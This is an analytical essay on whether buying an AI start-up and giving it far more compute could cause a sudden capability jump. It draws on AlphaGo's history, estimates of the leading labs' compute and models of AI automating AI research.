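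A start-up that could already do a fifth of the economy's mental work would be well known, and it could probably raise money for chips without selling itself. To surprise people, it would have to start out far less capable, and its buyer would then need an even larger k.

### What can go wrong

The method may stop improving when the developers scale it up, and they often can't tell from small tests whether it will. A cautious firm might therefore raise compute 1,000-fold in three tenfold steps. The first two runs would add little to the cost, since they would use only 1% and 10% as much compute as the last. They would add more to the development time, because the team would have to train, study and perhaps repair each version before starting the next. If the largest run failed after three months, a second attempt could use up much of the time the purchase was supposed to save.

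Data can run short as well. If model size and data grow at the same rate, a thousandfold increase in compute requires about 32 times as much data. A program that learns Go or mathematics can make its own practice problems and check the answers, but a robot that learns from physical trials has to wait for them to finish, however fast its computer is. A hundred robots running nonstop would collect 876,000 hours of experience in a year. To collect 32 times as much in that time, a buyer would have to build 3,100 more.

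Ideas can also be the bottleneck. Suppose a capability needs both 1,000 times as much compute, which would be available in five years, and a new idea, which researchers would find in ten. The capability would then arrive in ten years even if a buyer supplied the compute immediately. Having the compute early would help only if researchers used it to find the idea sooner.

Even a firm with a million chips may have few to spare. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that it was "compute constrained in the near term". Google's cloud business had more than $460 billion in signed but undelivered orders, nearly double the previous quarter's figure. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni said in the article on Advisor Perspectives that "Inside Google, every TPU has three suitors". Google's researchers compete for these chips with cloud customers, the search business and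 the teams that build Gemini, the company's main AI model.

While playing a board game, Dai photographed the board and asked Gemini who was winning, but neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. He wanted to build AI that understands images better, but decided that he would never get enough compute at Google for an unproven idea, so he left to found a start-up called Elorian. When Google paused research projects during the 2024 training run, some people abandoned their work altogether.

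If a buyer with a million chips can free only 1% of them, a start-up that had 1,000 chips gets ten times as many, rather than the 1,000 times it would get from using them all. If computing power would otherwise grow fourfold a year, this reduces the time saved from five years to 1.7, before subtracting any delays.

Google's compute shortage is weaker evidence about a method that its leaders already believe in. Pichai said they focus on giving Google's AI lab what it needs for the most advanced models, so a method that looked like a route to general-purpose AI might get compute first. But leaders can misjudge which methods could lead there. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo and Gemini, thought Google was giving too little compute to the later stages of training. He and a colleague believed that reinforcement learning was the next frontier and left in 2024 to found ReflectionAI. Developers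 have since greatly increased the compute they use for those stages.

The start-up may also have plenty of compute already. Anna Goldie said that Google offered her more compute to try to keep her. She left anyway, co-founded Ricursive Intelligence and raised $335 million. She says her company has obtained about as much compute as Google had offered, so going back would have meant a k of about 1. A large firm can also supply chips without taking over the company. Axios reported in August 2026 that Discovery Loop, a start-up that plans to automate AI research, has computing power and financial backing from Google.

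### A new kind of AI that needs little compute

The scenario is most dramatic if the method is both neglected and extremely efficient. Steven Byrnes thinks people will eventually find such a method. In *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (2025), he predicts that a small group will go from an unimpressive program to superintelligence within two years, and perhaps almost at once. This is the strongest current version of the argument because it gives a reason to expect an enormous amount of spare hardware.

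Byrnes thinks intelligence has a simple core that language models lack, and he bases his case on the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he regards the whole as more or less a single learning algorithm that begins in a random state. The algorithm cannot be extremely complicated, because the instructions for building the brain have to fit in the genome. Yet one brain design was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

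He expects one gaming GPU could run an AI with human ability at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. Training would take less than a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's total is 2×10^22 FLOP. Ten H100s doing 10^15 useful FLOP/s each would need about 23 days, and renting them at $2.50 an hour each would cost around $14,000. This roughly matches his guess that researchers would use about ten such chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

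If that is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and a start-up would not have to sell itself to do so. But a large buyer could still give it far more computing power. Going from ten H100s to all of Colossus 2 would be an increase of about 150,000 times, which would take 29 years at 1.5-fold annual growth or nearly nine at fourfold. The buyer could use the extra chips to run huge numbers of copies, or to train versions with many more artificial neurons. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips by then for hundreds of millions of AIs that work at human level and speed.

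Byrnes's most unusual claim is that getting from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence will take only zero to 30 person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027* puts that figure in the millions. Language models learn mostly by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but helps them less in going beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work out most of its understanding for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a sign language with its own grammar without being taught one. Byrnes thinks any obstacle that could keep such a system from superintelligence would also have kept it from doing impressive work in the first place, so the hardest research would already be done by the time people noticed the system.

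Byrnes cannot think of a bottleneck that would let a system do impressive work yet keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he asks anyone who expects slow progress to name one. If engineers did get stuck, they could draw on some 100,000 papers about how the brain works, which would be much easier to use once they understood the brain's general design.

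Byrnes argues that such a profitable method could exist without anyone having found it yet, although he concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money. People took surprisingly long to put wheels on suitcases, and the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was still unproved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. Another objection is that language models might find the new method themselves. Byrnes doubts they will, but he is mainly interested in what happens after the discovery, whether people or language models make it.

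He thought the wait would probably be 5 to 25 years, but said that nobody really knows. He also predicted that language models would never reach superintelligence, a claim that has become harder to defend. Genewein and colleagues recount that by 2026, AI had proved that solutions to a version of the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time, and had helped rewrite a 500,000-line program in another language in under two weeks. Such results don't rule out a far more efficient method, and the brain is still good evidence that one is possible. But a new kind of AI would now have to do much more to stand out, and people could use existing AI to help study and copy it.

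### Replies to Byrnes

In one reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that a weaker and less efficient version would come first. He thought people would try it on large clusters long before anyone could run it on a gaming GPU, and that they might combine it with language models. He expected that a system trained on a much larger cluster would be able to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before superintelligence could be trained on a gaming GPU.

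Greenblatt proposed that efficiency would be the bottleneck. To match top experts, an early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, and researchers would need time to eliminate that excess. One participant in the discussion put a human lifetime at roughly 3×10^23 FLOP, costing about $200,000. A thousand times as much would cost $200 million, which a large AI company could afford but nearly any basement project could not. If Greenblatt is right, access to a rich company's chips matters more than in Byrnes's version, but there would also be more warning.

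He also doubted that a simple core means little research is needed. He thought that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but that developers still needed many years to get from that core to the models of 2025. Byrnes replied in a July 2026 update that language models went through this long series of improvements largely because they depend on huge amounts of data and compute, and that a brain-like system wouldn't.

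Both sides use Go as evidence. In his essay for MIRI, Bensinger quoted the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as saying that Go programs went within a year from losing to the weakest professionals to being unbeatable. Greenblatt pointed out that programs had taken many years to progress through the whole range of human skill. A large buyer could provide at once the 30- to 300-fold increase in compute that, by Greenblatt's estimate, AlphaZero needed to go from the level of a skilled player to well above the best human.

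For general-purpose AI, he expected slower returns. He measured ability in standard deviations, which describe how widely people differ, and placed a skilled person 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman system 7.5 above it. Near the top of the human range, he expected each tenfold increase in compute to add about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, closing the gap of 5.5 would take roughly 40,000 times as much compute, more than a buyer could give any start-up that already had 100 H100s. But he thought returns might instead rise to 4 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, in which case 8 to 24 times as much compute would be enough.

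Another reader argued that evolution improves brains in small steps, each useful by itself, so the brain probably combines many separate innovations. If there were 20 and researchers had found only a few, they might have an AI that was very expensive to run or no more capable than an unskilled person. Someone else compared the problem to copying a steam engine. Inventors developed the engine through a series of cruder working machines, but a person who copies the finished one part by part may see nothing move until the last part is in place. This seems a fair answer to the point about evolution, though it doesn't show that the last part will be easy to find.

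One reader argued that GPUs are much worse than brains at moving information between distant parts of a network. He cited an OpenAI model's estimate, which he had not checked, that matching the brain at this would take 5,000 GPUs. A large firm could easily get that many, but a basement project could not afford them. If he is right, a superintelligence in a basement is less plausible, and a start-up would gain more from being bought by a large firm.

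Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group had built powerful AI. He gave a 10% chance of a smaller jump, in which new algorithms would suddenly bring at least two years' worth of progress before AI could fully automate AI research. He equated two years of progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that increase takes 2.6 years, but a forecaster who counted only cheaper chips would expect it to take 15 years.

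## What happened when AI start-ups gained large computing resources

Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 is the closest real case to the start-up story. The following year, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a professional Go player, which experts had thought was at least a decade away. Extra chips helped AlphaGo win that match, but it later improved mostly through better networks and training. Other labs have since obtained huge amounts of compute without being bought, and the leading ones got three to six times as much in 2025 as the year before. A buyer could still give a start-up a thousand times as much compute as it had, but only if the start-up was very small.

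### Google and DeepMind

Demis Hassabis and two others founded DeepMind in 2010, according to a University of Alberta timeline. Shead reports in *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* that Google bought the London company in 2014 for about £400 million. The sale gave DeepMind's scientists money and the freedom to do long-term research without earning revenue.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version of AlphaGo. One neural network proposed promising moves and another estimated who was winning. A search program used both to look ahead. The first network learned from 30 million positions in strong players' online games, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself.

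Training used 50 GPUs for three weeks on the human games, one day of self-play and one week on the network that judged positions. That adds up to about 35,000 GPU-hours, not counting the compute for the practice games that last network learned from. DeepMind could probably have paid for this much compute without being bought. But Google's contributions also included two of the paper's 20 authors and software for spreading the training over many machines.

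*Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) says that DeepMind trained AlphaGo for months with access to thousands of Google's TPUs, and that nobody had scaled up earlier Go programs to nearly the same level. This description fits later versions of AlphaGo better than the version that first beat a professional.

A group at the University of Edinburgh independently trained a network to predict expert Go moves, and it was right 44.4% of the time. AlphaGo's network reached 57%, and small gains in accuracy made AlphaGo a much stronger player. So somebody else might have built a strong Go program without Google's money, though perhaps some years later.

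DeepMind's founders did not think they would always need Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* says that Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to help make the company independent again. Their lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years without success.

### How much the extra hardware helped AlphaGo

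DeepMind tested the same trained program on different numbers of chips, with two seconds to choose each move. The 2016 paper gives these Elo ratings:

| GPUs during play | Rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 3,168 |

The second GPU added 557 points, perhaps because AlphaGo's two networks no longer had to share a chip. Further GPUs added much less. Going from 8 to 280 added 278 points, or about 180 for each tenfold increase. The versions with 64 or more GPUs also had many more ordinary processors, so the GPUs alone may have added even less.

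Changes to the method made a larger difference. On one machine with eight GPUs, AlphaGo's rating fell from 2,890 to 2,416 without the network that judged positions, and to 2,077 without the network that proposed moves. Crazy Stone, the strongest of the other programs in DeepMind's tests, was rated 1,929. Even with a single GPU, AlphaGo was rated about 250 points higher.

The extra machines still mattered in the first match against a professional. Fan Hui, the European champion, had a rating of 2,908, so AlphaGo on one machine was roughly his equal. With 176 GPUs, it had about a 79% chance of winning each game, and it beat him 5–0 in October 2015. This comparison depends on only ten games, the five in the match and five informal ones, two of which Fan Hui won.

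AlphaGo gained about 600 points in the five months after that match. At that pace, the 250 points from the extra machines equaled about two months of progress. More hardware made the first victory much more likely, but it does not explain why it came years before experts expected.

### From the first professional to the best players

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, later compared four versions on one scale:

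| Version | Notable result | Chips during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Won 60 online games out of 60, around New Year 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Lee Sedol had won 18 international titles. According to some reports, including Shead's, AlphaGo used 176 GPUs against him, but that was the hardware for the earlier match. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked human player, 3–0 in May 2017. This was 19 months after its first win over a professional.

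Several changes produced the gain of almost 600 points between the Fan and Lee versions. DeepMind made the networks larger, trained them for longer and gave the position-judging network better practice games. It also switched to TPUs, which could evaluate positions faster. Even if the new chips were ten times as fast in total, the earlier results suggest that they added only about 180 points.

Hardware used during play cannot explain the next improvement, from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master. Master used a twelfth as many TPUs but had a rating 1,119 points higher. At 180 points for each tenfold increase in chips, a gain of that size from chips alone would have required more than a million times as many. According to Okun, David Silver, who led the project, said the version that played Ke Jie used a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation.

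Much of the gain came from better network design. The researchers trained four networks on the same games and combined each with the same search program. Switching to a residual network, in which information can skip layers, added more than 600 points. Merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it 100 games to 0 after 72 hours. AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. The version of AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 used a network twice as deep and trained for 40 days.

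AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs during play, but its training took far more hardware. In three days of training, it played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is about 390 million seconds of play, so roughly 1,500 copies of the program must have been playing at once.

Tian, Ma and Zitnick (2019), who rebuilt the method at Facebook, wrote that a single training run takes days on thousands of TPUs, which most researchers could not get. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs just to generate practice games for AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess. That was 100 times as many chips as it had used to train the first AlphaGo's networks, and each TPU was probably faster than one of the GPUs used then.

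Google's compute therefore seems to have mattered more for the later versions of AlphaGo than for the first. It let DeepMind try a method that needed millions of practice games and see the result within days. But the increase in compute came over about two years, while DeepMind was also improving its methods, so AlphaGo's progress does not show what a sudden hundredfold increase would have done by itself.

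### Compute without a sale: OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and got their computing power through investments and contracts. Microsoft invested an initial $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its main supplier of computing power. OpenAI has since added other suppliers, including Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent chips to it.

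Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading labs use for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the computing power of one H100:

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,740,000 | 4.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,580,000 | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7 times |
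| Meta's AI lab | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0 times |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 635,000 | 3.1 times |

The estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's total for 2025 could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between the lab and the rest of the company. Still, the two labs that rent nearly all their computing power seem to have grown at least as fast as those inside a large firm. Anthropic had the largest increase, growing as much in 12 months as it would have in about 15 at the usual fourfold yearly rate.

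Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Under the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to past models, 17 times the training compute would raise a model's capability by about 0.48 units (0.168 × ln 17). The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, partly through better methods, so the extra compute alone would equal a little less than a year of progress.

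Even that may be too high, because OpenAI did not use all the new chips for training. In 2025, about half its compute served users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of its products. A lab that gets more chips can therefore improve its methods or serve more customers without training a much larger model.

Anthropic's spending has risen even more steeply. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about 90 times the 2023 rate. One of its largest sites is an Amazon campus in Indiana, which had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s.

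A lab can borrow against revenue it doesn't have yet. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion in debt connected with the project, much of which lenders arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. A promising start-up in the same position could get a very large number of chips without a rich parent company.

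Anthropic's models improved greatly over these years, but not mainly because its training runs kept getting larger. Most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic had more than a million H100-equivalents, which all together could do that many operations in a day or two. Most of its compute must therefore have gone to experiments and customers, and its researchers were improving their methods at the same time.

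### xAI, SpaceX and Cursor

Elon Musk's AI company xAI increased its compute unusually fast before it had a parent company. It was founded in 2023 and trained its Grok 2 model in 2024 on 20,000 H100 GPUs rented from Oracle. That September, it finished the first phase of Colossus, its own site in Memphis, with 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that another 100,000 were running by February 2025.

That was a tenfold increase over the Grok 2 cluster in about a year. At fourfold yearly growth, the same increase would have taken 20 months, so the fast construction saved less than a year. Epoch AI notes that xAI was then the only major company devoted to AI models that owned most of the compute it used.

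SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, later bought xAI and renamed it SpaceXAI. By mid-2026, SpaceX had computing power equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s at its Memphis sites, but it kept only part of it for its own lab. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the original Colossus and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from October for $920 million a month.

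These rentals suggest that SpaceX expected to earn more from some of its chips by renting them to competitors than by giving them to its own researchers. They also show that when chips are already running, a lab with enough money can quickly take over one of the largest computing sites in the world without buying the company that built it.

SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor, the maker of a popular AI programming tool, is the 2026 purchase most like the start-up story. In April, Cursor announced it would train models on Colossus because it had been "bottlenecked by compute". It had already increased reinforcement learning more than twentyfold between two versions of its Composer model, and it said each increase in compute had brought meaningfully better models.

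In early July, SpaceX and Cursor were about to release their first joint model, meant to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*). SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Cursor therefore got the compute months before the sale was final, and the first joint model took about three months.

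It is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the compute, because the joint work also combined Cursor's experience of training programming models with SpaceXAI's staff and existing Grok models. A fair test would retrain Cursor's last independent model on far more chips, with nothing else changed. The companies hoped to compete with existing models, which was a modest target by the standard of the start-up story.

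When the purchase was complete, Cursor said it would have access to the largest fleet of GPUs in the world. Epoch AI's estimates make this doubtful. Meta already owned NVIDIA GPUs equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s at the end of 2025, and SpaceX has rented out part of its own supply. Cursor was also worth $60 billion, so it could have rented a lot of compute by itself.

### When more compute was not enough

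Meta's AI lab ended 2025 with about a million H100-equivalents. Anthropic had 1.2 million, a difference well within the margin of error. That year, Meta spent $15 billion on a deal to hire the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and recruited heavily from competitors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the new lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher".

Meta's results have not yet matched its spending. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reported in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...* (November 2026) that Meta's Muse Wonder had scored 44 on its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Muse Wonder's score does not cover Muse Wonder Full, Meta's most capable model, and Meta had rebuilt its lab only the year before. But such a large gap between two labs that had similar compute at the end of 2025 suggests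 that methods, data and staff matter a great deal.

Before the reorganisation, Meta had also struggled to train a leading model with its chips. It built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000. That run was for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released.

Google had a similar problem earlier. It had the people and chips to build a leading chatbot, but OpenAI released ChatGPT first. Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher who helped invent the transformer, had predicted in an internal memo that language models would spread into people's lives and use most of the world's AI compute. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, write that Google's decision makers mostly ignored or even laughed at the memo.

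Shazeer left Google to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2024, Google hired him back along with some of his colleagues and paid a reported $2.7 billion, formally for a licence to the start-up's technology. Microsoft had made a similar deal in March, when it hired most of the staff of Inflection, including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of both Inflection and DeepMind. In June, Amazon hired the chief executive and part of the team of Adept, which was developing AI that could operate ordinary software.

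The buyers in these deals mainly wanted the start-ups' staff. Many of the researchers moved to the buyers' own models, so the deals did not show what the start-ups' methods could do with far more compute. Inflection had not been short of chips. In August 2023, Patel and Nishball listed it with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the firms with the most compute per researcher, but seven months later most of its staff had left.

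A buyer may also have little compute to give. In 2023, the data-software company Databricks bought MosaicML, a start-up that helped other firms train models, for $1.3 billion. Patel and Nishball considered both companies short of compute and thought Databricks would have to spend a similar amount on hardware to compete.

### What new start-ups can rent

David Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to work on Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up he had founded to build AI that learns mainly from its own experience. According to BriefGlance's *London's New AI Titan Seeks Superintelligence on Google Cloud* (2026), the company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. It then arranged to use one of the largest clusters of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs through Google's cloud business.

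If Ineffable spent half its money on compute in one year, it could keep about 25,000 H100-equivalents running at $2.50 an hour each. That is roughly 500 times as many chips as DeepMind used to train the first AlphaGo's networks, and each one is far more powerful. But at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 70 times as much computing power as this.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much computing power other new labs can afford. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025, half of which would rent about 68,000 H100-equivalents for a year. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had raised $2 billion, half of which would rent about 46,000. Both labs may prefer to spend the money more slowly.

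Antonoglou's start-up, ReflectionAI, has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power. Google's contract with SpaceX works out to about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent. If ReflectionAI pays the same price, it gets about 46,000 H100-equivalents. How much computing power Discovery Loop gets from Google is not public.

Google can profit from start-ups like these by renting them chips or investing in them, without first deciding that their methods deserve a large share of its own research budget.

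### Whether a thousandfold increase is still possible

A start-up's spending largely determines how much a buyer could add. The table below assumes that the start-up rents H100s all year at $2.50 an hour and that the buyer has as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents:

| Start-up's yearly spending on compute | H100s it can run | Increase if the buyer gives it everything | Increase if the buyer gives it a tenth |
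|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 46 | 37,000 times | 3,700 times |
| $10 million | 460 | 3,700 times | 370 times |
| $100 million | 4,600 | 370 times | 37 times |
| $1 billion | 46,000 | 37 times | 3.7 times |

A buyer able to free a tenth of its chips could therefore give a thousandfold increase only to a start-up spending less than about $4 million a year on compute. On the estimate above, Ineffable would get about seven times as much compute as it has now. If compute grows fourfold a year, that would save Ineffable 1.4 years, minus any delays.

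Google could offer ReflectionAI more computing power than OpenAI could. Epoch AI estimates that Google had the equivalent of about 3.4 million H100 chips in operation at the end of 2025, but roughly half served its cloud customers and DeepMind used a large part of the rest. Even the whole fleet would give ReflectionAI only about 75 times the computing power it can rent from SpaceX.

The world's supply of AI compute limits how much a leading lab could suddenly gain. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of all AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. If it took over every other AI chip in the world, it would have only about seven to ten times as much compute as before. The five leading labs together probably used less than half of the total.

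A few firms held most of the remaining chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. To use chips for a new method, they would have to take them from other work. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending, expected to reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

A small team with a neglected method could therefore still make large, rapid gains after being bought and given far more computing power. A group that spends $1 million a year on compute would need about 46,000 H100s to increase its compute a thousandfold, which is less than 3% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Renting them for three months would cost about $250 million. A large firm could easily afford that, but so could a start-up with a first funding round as large as Ineffable's.

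## How AI that does AI research could prolong a jump

A buyer's spare chips can produce one jump and then run out. But if the improved system can do AI research, it may find better software for the same chips, and that software could then do even more research. Progress would keep accelerating only if each doubling of total research effort more than doubled software quality. Most published estimates are slightly above that threshold, but they come from years in which researchers' compute also grew every year.

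### The feedback loop

Suppose a lab's chips can run a million copies of an AI researcher, and the copies find a way to halve the compute that each one needs. The same chips can then run two million copies, which doubles the labour available to find the next improvement. Nobody has to build a factory or a power station, so this cycle could repeat much faster than one that depends on better chips.

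The starting workforce could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of 20 million researchers (2 million to 200 million, allowing for uncertainty), while leading AI companies employ only thousands.

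That estimate assumes an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that the first one might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until better software reduced the computation needed.

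### When progress speeds up and when it slows

Economists describe the loop with a model that they also use for other kinds of research:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the quality of the software, measured by how much research a fixed set of chips can do with it. R is the research input, and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra research input speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β describes how much harder it gets to find improvements as the software gets better.

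If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, meaning r = λ/β is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

The table shows how many months each doubling takes if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Eth and Davidson think the efficiency of AI software has been doubling roughly every six months.

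| Doubling | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.2 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Third | 4.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Fourth | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| All five | about 23 | 30 | about 44 |

Each doubling takes 13% less time than the last at β = 0.8, and 19% more at β = 1.25. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would take only 46 months, which is impossible on real chips. At some point r has to fall below 1, but the equation doesn't predict when.

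Progress can be fast even while it is slowing. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still becomes about 30 times as good in under a year.

### What a one-off increase in compute adds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles the pace. Gan chose the square-root relationship for illustration and did not estimate it from data.

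In Gan's main scenario, it takes 18 months to go from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Research gets faster as the AI improves and compute keeps growing, so the second half of this progress takes only about three months. By Gan's formula, a lab that suddenly quadrupled its compute at the start would finish in about 11 months, and one that got a hundred times as much would finish in about three months.

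Under the square-root rule, quadrupling compute would halve every time in the table. At r = 0.8, where the loop could not sustain itself, the first four doublings would take 16 months instead of 32. The fifth would take six months, as long as the first would have taken without the extra compute, so the extra compute would offset the slowdown over four doublings.

With a hundredfold increase, the software would double about nine times in the first year, compared with a little under twice without it. A purchase could therefore lead to a year of very fast progress even with r below 1. This estimate combines assumptions from two simple models, though, and the first doubling would take only 18 days. Most large training runs take longer than that, so the lab would have to find improvements that don't need a long run.

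### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. People have done nearly all of that research so far, so they compared past software progress with the growth in human effort:

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
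| Solvers for logic problems such as 3-SAT | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

All but the last estimate come from Epoch AI. For image recognition, it measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in the field. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. The median algorithm became 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4.

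Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate to between 1 and 4, because most of the data leave out improvements made after pre-training and abilities that older systems lacked altogether. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed supply of chips. Both adjustments are judgements, and they matter more than the differences between most of the fields. Eth and Davidson gave a 30% to 60% chance that progress would accelerate if AI took over all AI research and hardware stayed the same.

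Chan and colleagues use newer estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty ranges for two of the three extend below 1. Averaging the estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling would take 24% less time than the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

Such estimates may be too high because researchers had more compute every year. Gundlach's team found that some of the most valuable innovations bring large gains only in large training runs, so a lab with a fixed number of chips might not have benefited from them. The estimates could also be too low because they treat a better researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, whereas an exceptional researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

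### Whether researchers can make up for a lack of compute

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a lab has enough chips for only 100 large experiments a year, a million extra AI researchers may propose better experiments, but the lab still can't run more than 100 a year.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how labs responded to prices. When staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab raises its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. If σ is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps research input, however many AI researchers a lab has.

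In that case, progress could accelerate only if improvements became easier to find as software got better. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because if it were true, a constant number of human researchers could also have produced an explosion.

They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute directly, σ was 2.58, which suggested that labour could replace compute. They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, meaning experiments almost as large as the lab's main training runs, and σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

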